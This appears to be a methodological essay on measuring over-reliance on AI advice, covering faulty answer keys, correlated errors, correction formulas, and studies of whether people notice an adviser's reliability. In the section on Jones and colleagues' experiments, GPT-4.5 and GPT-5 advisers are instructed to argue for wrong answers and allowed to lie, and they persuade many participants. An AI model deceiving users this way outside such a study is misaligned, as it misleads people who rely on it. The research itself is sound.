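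*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes in cases they would consistently decide the same way, but only where that consistency is thought to come from expertise. The condition matters because if everyone at a child-welfare hotline follows the same rule of thumb, they will agree whether or not the rule is any good.

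Adjudication works well when a question has a factual answer, the experts have the evidence they need, and they form their views separately before conferring. It works less well for bone age, where the experts may be using different standards, and it can't show whether a defendant's risk justifies jail. A panel can still produce an answer in those cases, but the answer will partly reflect who was on the panel. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping only the questions on which the experts agreed from the start, but those will tend to be easier questions, and people need an adviser less for them.

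## How far does a faulty answer key distort the result?

If one in ten entries in an answer key is wrong, measured over-reliance can be off by much more than a tenth, and the distortion grows as the agent gets better.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person and an agent initially disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right on each. Some experiments, such as *Adjust for Trust* (2025), score switching only on such disagreements. The agent is right on 800 of the questions. People switch to its answer 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so their true over-reliance is 30%. Now suppose a random 10% of the key's entries are wrong.

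| | Questions | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that counts as wrong | 180 | 54 |
| Right advice that counts as wrong | 80 | 56 |
| Right advice that counts as right | 720 | 504 |
| Wrong advice that counts as right | 20 | 6 |

The experimenter can't tell the first row from the second. She sees 260 questions with apparently wrong advice and 110 switches, so she reports over-reliance of 42%. On the 740 questions with apparently right advice, people switched 510 times, or 69%. The gap between how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice has shrunk from 40 points to about 27.

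In general, when the key's errors are random:

measured over-reliance = [(1 − a)(1 − e)w + aer] / [(1 − a)(1 − e) + ae]

Here a is the share of disagreements in which the agent is right, and e is the share of answer key entries that are wrong. People switch to right advice at rate r and to wrong advice at rate w.

Under-reliance barely moves, from 30% to 31%, because only 20 of the 740 apparently right answers are really wrong.

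The faulty key also understates improvements. Suppose an explanation lowers the share of wrong advice that people accept from 30% to 20%. Measured over-reliance then falls from 42% to 35%, a drop of 7 points instead of 10. Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that random misclassification of a yes-or-no outcome, or of who received a treatment, generally makes the treatment's effect look smaller than it is.

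### Why better agents make it worse

If the agent is instead right in 95% of the disagreements, with people's behaviour and the key's error rate unchanged, it makes only 50 mistakes, 45 of which are scored as wrong. But the key's errors also cause 95 right answers to be scored as wrong. People switch on 80 of these 140 questions, so measured over-reliance is 57%, and the measured gap between how often people follow good and bad advice is only 13 points. The 10-point improvement from the explanation would appear as a three-point improvement.

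The table shows measured over-reliance for other combinations. The true figure is always 30%.

| Agent right in | 1% of key wrong | 5% of key wrong | 10% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of disagreements | 32% | 37% | 42% |
| 95% of disagreements | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| 99% of disagreements | 50% | 64% | 67% |

As an agent makes fewer mistakes, the number of errors in the key stays the same, so those errors account for a larger share of the agent's apparent mistakes. The share is 31% for the agent that is 80% accurate and 68% for the one that is 95% accurate. It reaches half when the agent is as accurate as the key.

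A faulty answer key distorts the results of many experiments less than the lower rows suggest. The two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were right on 71% and 64% of questions. An agent is also usually right less often when it disagrees with the person than it is overall. If Ines is right 65% of the time and her mistakes are independent of the agent's, an agent that is right on 95% of all questions is right in about 91% of their disagreements.

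Tests of AI models show the same pattern with real labelling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that other researchers had rechecked by hand. About 11% of the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images where a single older classifier disagreed with the original label, and to 61% among images where all 66 classifiers did.

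Software tests can have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that one of its models had not consistently solved. In 59.4% of them, the automated tests or the problem description had serious flaws, although three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

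An experimenter who runs an instance-level manipulation finds examples of wrong advice by looking for questions on which the agent's answer differs from the key. With the 95% agent, about two thirds of the "wrong" advice she collects would be right. If she then gives participants feedback from the key, she teaches them to distrust correct advice.

Random errors take fairly little work to correct. The experimenter can recheck only the answers that count as wrong, 260 instead of 1,000 in the first example. If the check is accurate, it removes the 80 false alarms, and 54 switches on the remaining 180 questions give the true figure of 30%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* used a similar method, inspecting every question that at least one of several models had missed. For most of its 15 benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent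 failures. The researchers point out that this method misses any faulty answer that all the models share.

### When the agent and the key share mistakes

The agent and the key are likely to share mistakes when the agent learned from labels like those in the key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined how image classifiers did on mislabelled test images. Larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels, such as common confusions between animals.

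Suppose the 100 faulty entries in the first example all fall on questions that the agent also gets wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so the agent and the key must match on these questions, and 100 of the agent's 200 mistakes count as right. The agent appears to be right in 90% of disagreements instead of 80%, and people who accepted those 100 wrong answers seem to have relied on the agent appropriately.

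The measured number of harmful switches falls, but the measured over-reliance rate may not. If people accept 30% of the mistakes the AI shares with the answer key and 30% of its other mistakes, the measured rate is still 30%. If the shared mistakes are more convincing, and people accept 50% of them but only 10% of the others, the measured rate is 10%.

Some evidence suggests that shared mistakes are convincing. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) gave six dermatologists images of skin lesions that several AI models had all misdiagnosed. The dermatologists were right 29.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for images that every model had diagnosed correctly. Wrong labels probably don't explain the difference, because laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels for the difficult images whose source the researchers could trace.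 An answer key based on expert opinion would often have been wrong on the same images as the AI, though not always with the same wrong diagnosis.

A key made by another AI carries the same risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, less accurate models looked better than they were and more accurate models looked worse, because no model got credit for a right answer when the key was wrong.

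Rechecking only disagreements can't find these mistakes. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes a test of an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The study treated a case as settled when the radiology report and the AI agreed, so any clot that both missed counted as a correct negative. Two doctors reviewed the remaining cases with the AI's output visible, so their answers may reflect some reliance on the tool they were checking.

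A faulty answer key can greatly distort measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a researcher compares a test that detects 80% of infections with a reference test that detects only half. If the two tests' errors are independent, the comparison gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results are moderately correlated among infected people, the test appears to detect 96%.

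A correct accuracy figure doesn't prove that the key is safe either. The agent that is right in 95% of disagreements makes 50 mistakes. If the key has 100 errors, 50 could fall on those mistakes and 50 on questions the agent gets right. The agent's measured accuracy would still be 95%, but all 50 answers counted as wrong would be right. Measured over-reliance would be 70%, even though every switch counted towards it would have been a good decision.

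### Corrections and bounds

If the key's errors are random and the experimenter knows how common they are, she can work backwards to the true figure. Let m and n be the numbers of questions on which the advice counts as wrong and right, and x and y the switches on each:

corrected over-reliance = [(1 − e)x − ey] / [(1 − e)m − en]

In the first example, this is (0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 510) / (0.9 × 260 − 0.1 × 740) = 48/160 = 30%. Epidemiologists use similar corrections, and *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* derives them for vaccine studies.

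With a very good agent, the correction requires an unrealistically precise estimate of the key's error rate. If the experimenter knows only that the rate is between 9% and 11%, the corrected figure is between 28% and 32% for the 80% agent, but between 17% and 38% for the 95% agent.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to the key's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* used simulated data to test several corrections used in medicine, and all performed poorly when the test's errors were related to the reference's.

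The cautious alternative is to calculate the lowest and highest results that fit the data. In the first example, suppose the experimenter knows that 100 entries are wrong but not which ones. The extremes occur if all 100 are questions on which the advice counts as wrong. If people switched on all of them, removing them leaves 10 switches on 160 questions, or 6%. If people kept their own answer on all of them, removing them leaves 110 switches on 160 questions, or 69%. True over-reliance could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 69%, a range too wide to be much use.

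Knowing more about the errors can narrow the range considerably. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, applied this to a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of infections when compared with a laboratory test. If the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm, the true figure is between 20% and 23.9%. The range is this narrow partly because the laboratory test can err in only one direction under these assumptions. Experimenters who study AI advice will seldom know that much about their answer key.

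Bounds can also show that an agent may be more accurate than its answer key. Obradović gives an invented example in which a reference test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test's accuracy for each group could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the new test is more likely than not to repeat the reference test's mistakes, the upper limit falls to 90%.

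### More raters and rival keys

Another remedy is to ask several experts each question, which works to the extent that they make different mistakes. Polling AI models may not be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

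Experimenters can also keep the raters' disagreement in the answer key instead of settling it by vote. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that two votes out of three mean something very different from three out of three, and describes accuracy measures that work with such graded labels. *STABLEVAL* (2026) also estimates how strict or reliable each rater is and how ambiguous each question is.

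But graded labels alone do not correct the over-reliance rate. In the first example, advice marked wrong has a 69% chance of being wrong, and advice marked right has a 3% chance of being wrong. If the experimenter weights every question by these chances, she gets an over-reliance rate of 45%, which is even further from the truth than 42%. The weights are correct on average, but they are the same whether or not someone switched, although switches are more likely to have followed right advice.

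A better use of the raters' votes is to report results separately for questions with high and low agreement, as *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists' labels for chest X-rays with the majority vote of five others. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when the vote was three to two. Guessing would give 50%. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice on a three-to-two case may therefore be as competent as one who accepts it. Elangovan and colleagues add that an adjudicator gives only one more opinion.

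If the experts follow different standards, as with the atlases for bone age, the experimenter can score the results under each one. Guo did this with two separate sets of corrections to ImageNet. The two sets disagreed about whether the original label was right for 14% of images, but in both, wrong labels were concentrated among the images that every classifier missed. Of those images, 61% had a wrong label by one set and 69% by the other. Likewise, a finding about trust that holds under every plausible key is unlikely to come from the choice of key, unless the keys share mistakes. If over-reliance is 20% under one key and 50% under another, the experimenter should report both, because an average would hide that the result depends on the standard.

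### Dropping the disputed questions

Many researchers prefer to remove disputed questions. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared each reader of eye images with two others and excluded every case where those two disagreed. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the study then no longer covers decisions on the disputed cases.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports how often an AI and dermatologists each included the correct skin condition in their top three diagnoses. The table sorts the cases in the paper's clinic dataset by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed.

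| Panel's agreement | Share of cases | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 29.5% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two of three agreed | 29.5% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| None agreed | 40.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |

Keeping only the unanimous cases would discard about 70% of the data. On those cases, dermatologists were 10 points more accurate than the AI and had little need of its advice. On the others, they were about as accurate as the AI, so deciding whether to trust it was much harder. In a second dataset, dermatologists were more accurate than the AI at every level of agreement, but their lead fell from 23 points on the unanimous cases to 11 on the most disputed ones. The figures for disputed cases are uncertain because they depend on a disputed answer key.

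Dropping disputed cases also tends to remove the agent's mistakes. The dermatologists in Cino's study agreed with each other less on the images the AI models had misdiagnosed. A study that kept only agreed cases would therefore have fewer examples of wrong advice, and those would probably be easier to spot. Doctors could then appear good at catching the AI's errors because the study had left out the ones they would have missed.

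## Do participants notice a change in reliability if they are not told the right answers?

Suppose an experimenter uses a perfect answer key to build two advisers, one that is right on 90% of the income questions and one that is right on 66%. A participant sees the advisers' predictions, some of which match her own, but isn't told which are right. If she trusts both advisers equally, she may not care about accuracy, or she may not know that one was more accurate.

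### How reliability reaches a person

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with the trustworthiness assessment model, which assumes that nobody can observe an agent's trustworthiness directly. People infer it from cues, such as a published accuracy figure, the look of the interface, a company's logo, a colleague's opinion or an obviously wrong answer. The model comes from psychological work on how people judge each other's personalities. For example, we infer that someone is outgoing from how much they talk.

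A person's impression matches the agent's real trustworthiness only if four conditions hold. The table applies them to Ines and an agent the experimenter has made worse by adding noise.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | the cue depends on how trustworthy the agent is | she goes by the layout of the screen, which is the same for both versions |
| Availability | the person has access to the cue | nobody shows her the right answers |
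| Detection | the person notices the cue | she clicks past the screen with the agent's score |
| Utilisation | the person interprets and weighs the cue correctly | she puts a low score down to bad luck |

The model is theoretical and was presented without an experiment, but it can help explain why a manipulation has no effect. Noise changes the agent's accuracy but almost no other cue. If participants can't recognise wrong answers, the manipulation fails the model's second condition, however strong it is.

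Two people can also read the same cue correctly and still trust the agent differently. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a medical system that a novice might find trustworthy at 85% accuracy, while an expert, who does better alone, might demand 95%.

### Telling people the accuracy

An experimenter can supply the missing cue by giving participants an accuracy figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes stated accuracy, which participants are told before they start, from observed accuracy, which is how well the agent does on the questions they see.

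In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about a person and that person's date, guessed whether the person wanted to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their guess. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These were the real accuracies of four models that the researchers had trained and tested on 500 other cases. They then picked 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

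The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained, before and after that screen.

| Measure | Before the screen | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Agreement rate | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These effects are small but clearly not due to chance. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference. People followed a model more when told it was 90% or 95% accurate than when told it was 60% accurate, although the predictions were identical. The stated accuracy alone was therefore enough to change their trust.

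A second experiment, with 757 people, used models that were right on 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. People who had seen a score of 100% still trusted a model more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. Among people who had seen a score of 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a significant difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied the score on the first 20 dates between 55%, 80% and 100%, then gave everyone the same predictions on the last 20. People followed the model more when they had seen a higher score, whatever its stated accuracy.

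Participants "observed" the score only by reading it on a screen, which didn't show which predictions had been wrong. Everyone in the three experiments saw that screen, so the results can't show whether people would have noticed, without being told, that a model was right 55% of the time.

In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the screen in every group, even among people who had been told that the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. This is probably because the screen also showed participants their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. Feedback therefore changes how much people trust themselves as well as how much they trust the agent.

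Twenty questions also give little evidence of a model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only a weak reason to doubt a stated accuracy of 90%. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same speed-dating task and added the model's confidence in each prediction. The model's score on 20 dates still affected most measures of trust more than its confidence did, and Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may give such a short record too much weight.

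### Judging an agent by whether it agrees

People who aren't told how accurate a model is can judge it by their own opinions. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict the outcomes of 30 speed dates and gave them no information about the model's accuracy. For the first 20 dates, people in a pilot study had felt sure of their answers, though the majority was wrong about six. Three models were each right about 14 of these 20 dates, but one matched the majority's answer on 40% of them, one on 70% and one on 100%. To keep accuracy equal, Lu and Yin reversed a wrong prediction each time they reversed a right one.

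All three models then made the same predictions about ten dates on which people felt unsure. Participants who had encountered the most agreeable model switched to its answer more often than those who had encountered the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They did so whether the advice was right or wrong. They also guessed that their model had been more accurate and rated it as more competent and reliable, although all three models had identical scores.

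When Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 new participants and revealed the model's score after the first 20 dates, agreement no longer had a significant effect, but the score did. People seem to use agreement as a substitute for knowing the model's accuracy, and to stop when they are told the real figure.

Whether agreement is a good substitute depends on how often the person is right. Suppose a person is right on a share c of yes-or-no questions, the agent is right on a share a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

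agreement = ca + (1 − c)(1 − a) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)a

The table applies this to the two advisers from the start of the section.

| How often the person is right | Agrees with the 90% agent | Agrees with the 66% agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 65% | 62% | 55% | 7 points |
| 80% | 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| 95% | 86% | 64% | 22 points |

Ines is right 65% of the time, so in 20 questions she would agree with the better adviser about 12 times and with the worse one about 11 times. She has almost no chance of noticing that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting which adviser is better by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 730 questions with each, because she can only compare their answers with her own. Someone who sees the right answers would need about 43 with each.

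She could do much better by paying attention to the questions she is sure about. If she is right on 95% of those, about 60 of them with each adviser would be enough. So the people in Lu and Yin's experiment were using a sensible method, but it works only if their confidence is justified. If they are confidently wrong, they will trust an agent more for sharing their mistakes.

### An assistant that is always wrong

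Someone who talks to a chatbot also hears its reasons, which might reveal that it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that differed as much as possible in reliability.

The researchers wrote 30 questions with two options each, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of a pilot group got this right. Across all 30 questions, the pilot group averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

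In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered every question and rated their confidence. Each then had five short text conversations with "an advisor", the language model GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record, and covered the two questions the student had got right with most confidence and the two they had got wrong with most confidence. The adviser argued for the right answer all four times for some students, twice for others and never for the rest. After each conversation, students gave a new answer and saw the correct one.

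The fifth conversation was the test, and it covered a question the student had been unsure about. The adviser always argued against the student's first answer, so the adviser was right for about half of the students. Jones and colleagues measured the switch rate, which is how often students changed to the adviser's answer.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students and never showed them the correct answers.

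| Adviser's record | Switched, with feedback (Experiment 1) | Switched, without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| right 4 times out of 4 | 95% | 90% |
| right 2 times out of 4 | 80% | 88% |
| right 0 times out of 4 | 61% | 89% |

The adviser's record affected how well it persuaded participants only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded them as well as one that had been right every time.

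Even with feedback, 61% is a lot of trust in an adviser with four known errors. This is partly because students had little confidence in their own answers to these questions, averaging 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. Four rounds of feedback and about 40 people per group were enough to distinguish the perfect adviser from the one with four errors, but the switch rates for the adviser that was right half the time weren't significantly different from those for either of the others.

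### Feedback assigned at random

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so something other than feedback could have caused the difference. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion much harder, because the last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

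Half of the students had no conversation. They saw a static hint, a single message stating which answer was correct and giving no reasons.

| | Switched after a record of 4 out of 4 | Switched after a record of 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

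The pattern was the same as before. In conversations without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong had a slightly higher switch rate, but chance could easily explain the difference. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that a perfect record could have raised the switch rate by about 10 points at most, compared with 46 points when students got feedback. So this null result is fairly informative and doesn't just reflect a small sample.

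Static hints persuaded fewer people, but their record of accuracy also mattered when students got feedback. Jones and colleagues expected conversation to make people more sensitive to an adviser's record. They found no significant evidence of this in the switch rates, so people may learn whether a source is usually right regardless of the form its advice takes.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well than the others. When the adviser had a perfect record, 67% of students with feedback switched, compared with 38% of those without it, so confirming that the adviser was right seems to have raised trust considerably. As in the speed-dating experiments, students who received feedback also learned about themselves, because each found out that two of their four confident answers had been wrong.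 That could explain some of the rise from 38% to 67%, but not the gap between 67% and 21%, because those two groups learned the same thing about their first answers.

The students who switched gave up a correct answer, but that doesn't make their trust unreasonable. Their adviser had been right four times out of four, while their own most confident answers had been right half the time.

### Noticing a bad answer without noticing a bad adviser

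Participants who got no feedback could still partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they sided with it 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a wrong one. Static hints produced no such difference. The conversations exposed the weaker arguments, perhaps because participants could ask questions.

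How strongly people resisted false claims depended on how confident they were in their first answer. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident were about 17 points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood, compared with about one point for people who were 50% confident.

Students who had resisted the bad adviser's arguments trusted it no less on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An instance-level measure would have shown that they could tell right advice from wrong on questions they felt sure about, even though the agent-level measure showed that they had formed no lower opinion of the agent.

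Earlier research was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people for the dates of historical events and found that they could recognise better advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that a numerical answer can be visibly absurd. For example, people can tell that an adviser is unreliable if it dates the United States constitution to 1450. When there are only two options, however, either may seem plausible, especially if a fluent chatbot defends it.

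Their design also removed the cue that Lu and Yin's participants had relied on. Each student discussed two questions they had got right and two they had got wrong, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice. In the formula above, c was exactly 50%, so agreement carried no information. This deliberate control makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means that the experiments probably underestimate what people notice on ordinary questions, where their confident answers are usually right. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that students and other participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

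### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited adults in the United States online and randomly assigned some to be advisers, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Other participants got advice from GPT-5, a later model. All 263 participants who received advice also got feedback. The adviser's record was either perfect or two correct answers out of four. On the final question, participants were about 90% confident on average, and the adviser was right half the time.

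A perfect record raised the AI's success on the final question from 55% to 90%. For human advisers, it rose from 45% to 51%, which could be due to chance. So the same difference in reliability, confirmed by the same feedback, had a large effect on trust in the AI but little or no effect on trust in human advisers.

One possible reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain why their answer was right. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall. Feedback may then show that the adviser was right, but the conversation suggests they were just lucky. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI recognised it, so their expectations of AI may be another reason.

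### How far these results carry

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing for correct answers. People with money or health at stake might check the advice more carefully. Experiment 4 used a broader group, but every condition included feedback, so the most striking result comes only from students.

The questions were unusually hard, and people who know little about a subject have few ways to catch errors. The results therefore fit someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic better than a specialist who asks about her own field. The questions were also chosen to be misleading, unlike most questions people ask, so the results may apply less well to everyday use.

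Participants had only four conversations in which to judge each adviser, and in Experiment 1 the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. Someone who uses the same assistant for months may pick up signs that four conversations can't reveal. But the contrast was between 100% and 0% reliability. If people can't tell those apart after four conversations, they are unlikely to tell 95% from 85% in an equally short test.

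The advisers' errors were also deliberate. A model told to defend a falsehood may argue more skilfully than one that is merely mistaken, or it may give in under questioning. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood. GPT-5 never did, so the rate for GPT-4.5 alone was higher. GPT-4.5 gave in 54% of the time on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, because it had to argue that the starter reaches half its tenth-day size on day five instead of day nine. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so nobody can repeat the first three experiments exactly, and newer models may give fewer clues that their answers are false.

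### Checking whether people noticed

An experiment may find no effect of reliability on trust for several reasons. The manipulation may not have gone as planned, for instance because the model gave in. Participants may not have noticed the change in reliability. Or they may have noticed it and trusted the agent just as much.

Separate checks can distinguish these cases. For the first, the experimenter can check the record of what participants saw. Lu and Yin confirmed that their three models had agreed with participants on 45%, 67% and 90% of the first 20 dates, close to the intended 40%, 70% and 100%. For the second, the experimenter can ask participants how often they think the agent was right or wrong, as Jones and colleagues did on a seven-point scale after the last conversation.

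| Situation | Did estimates of the adviser's errors follow its record? | Did switching follow its record? |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with feedback (Experiments 1, 3 and 4) | yes | yes |
| Human adviser, with feedback (Experiment 4) | yes | no |
| AI, without feedback (Experiment 2) | partly | no |
| AI, without feedback (Experiment 3) | no | no |

The switching results in the last three rows are similar, but the estimates suggest different explanations. People knew that some of the human advisers had a better record but didn't act on it. In Experiment 3, students without feedback gave similar estimates for an adviser that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. They hadn't noticed the difference, so we can't tell from their switching whether they care about reliability.

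In Experiment 2, students without feedback had some suspicion of the unreliable advisers, but couldn't tell one that was wrong half the time from one that was wrong every time. On the seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more frequent errors, they rated the adviser that was always right 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each. With feedback, the corresponding ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6.

It would be better to ask participants for a percentage, as Lu and Yin did, because the experimenter can compare it directly with the agent's real accuracy. Asking about accuracy halfway through may make participants start looking for mistakes, so it is safer to ask after the trust measurements are complete. Even then, participants may assume the agent was good because they kept following its advice.

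Dropping the participants who didn't notice would defeat the purpose of assigning agents at random. People who notice errors probably know more about the subject, and more participants will notice errors when the agent is bad. The remaining groups would therefore differ in knowledge as well as in the agent they met.

### Should the experimenter give feedback?

The manipulation works because participants are told the right answers, but many real users never are. Jones and colleagues point out that people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and that the outcome that would reveal it may come late or never.

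Participants who get feedback after every question may therefore adjust their trust well in the laboratory but not outside it. If they get no feedback, their trust may not vary with the adviser's reliability, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that people are gullible. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the students in Experiment 2 made no demonstrable error of reasoning, because they had no reliable evidence that their adviser was bad.

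Both conditions are useful as long as the experimenter doesn't confuse their purposes. The condition with feedback tests whether people adjust their trust when they can see how reliable the agent is, while the condition without feedback tests whether they can work out its reliability for themselves. Running both with random assignment, as in Experiment 3, also helps explain the lack of an effect in the groups without feedback. The effect in the feedback groups shows that the difference in reliability was large enough to matter to people, so the lack of an effect in the other groups is much harder to dismiss as the result of a weak manipulation.

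Most real use falls between these extremes. A programmer finds out within seconds whether suggested code runs, but may not find out for months whether it is secure. An experimenter studying a particular setting can copy the feedback people get there, including its delays and gaps.

Realistic feedback can even mislead. In the invented loan example from earlier, the officers and the agent disagreed about 110 applicants. The officers approved 50 of these against the agent's advice, and 30 repaid, so the agent was wrong in 60% of the disagreements the officers could check. They turned down the other 60 and never learned whether those applicants would have repaid. If all 60 would have, the agent was right in 80 of the 110 disagreements, or 73%, and officers who judged it by the outcomes they saw would have trusted it too little.

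To reproduce that situation, the experimenter needs to know how all 110 cases would have turned out, and then hide some of the outcomes from participants. So even a study of poor feedback works best with questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

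## Can the experimenter create questions whose answers are known?

An experimenter can create questions with reliable answers instead of searching for them. She can take cases that someone has already checked and add mistakes to the agent's advice, or ask about a text that her participants haven't read. She can also ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, or make up a task and write its rules.

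| Method | Why she knows the right answer | When she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting errors in checked cases | someone established the answer earlier | before the experiment |
| Hiding a text | people who read all of it agreed on the answer | before the experiment |
| Asking about the future | the event happens or doesn't | often weeks or months later |
| Inventing a task | she wrote the rules | before the experiment |

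### Planted errors in medical cases

Medicine is a convenient field for planting errors because hospitals keep records of cases that doctors have already settled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The radiologists believed the system was a newly developed product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. The press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from RSNA, the society that published the study, shows a mock interface with a heatmap that readers could turn off.

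Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to describe breast images and decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
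| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Everyone read with suggestions, so the study can't show how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* made that comparison for a different task, with nine readers judging 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With 30 readings per group, the result for very experienced readers is imprecise. But the drop among inexperienced readers is large, and hard cases can't explain it because the same readers judged the same scans without AI.

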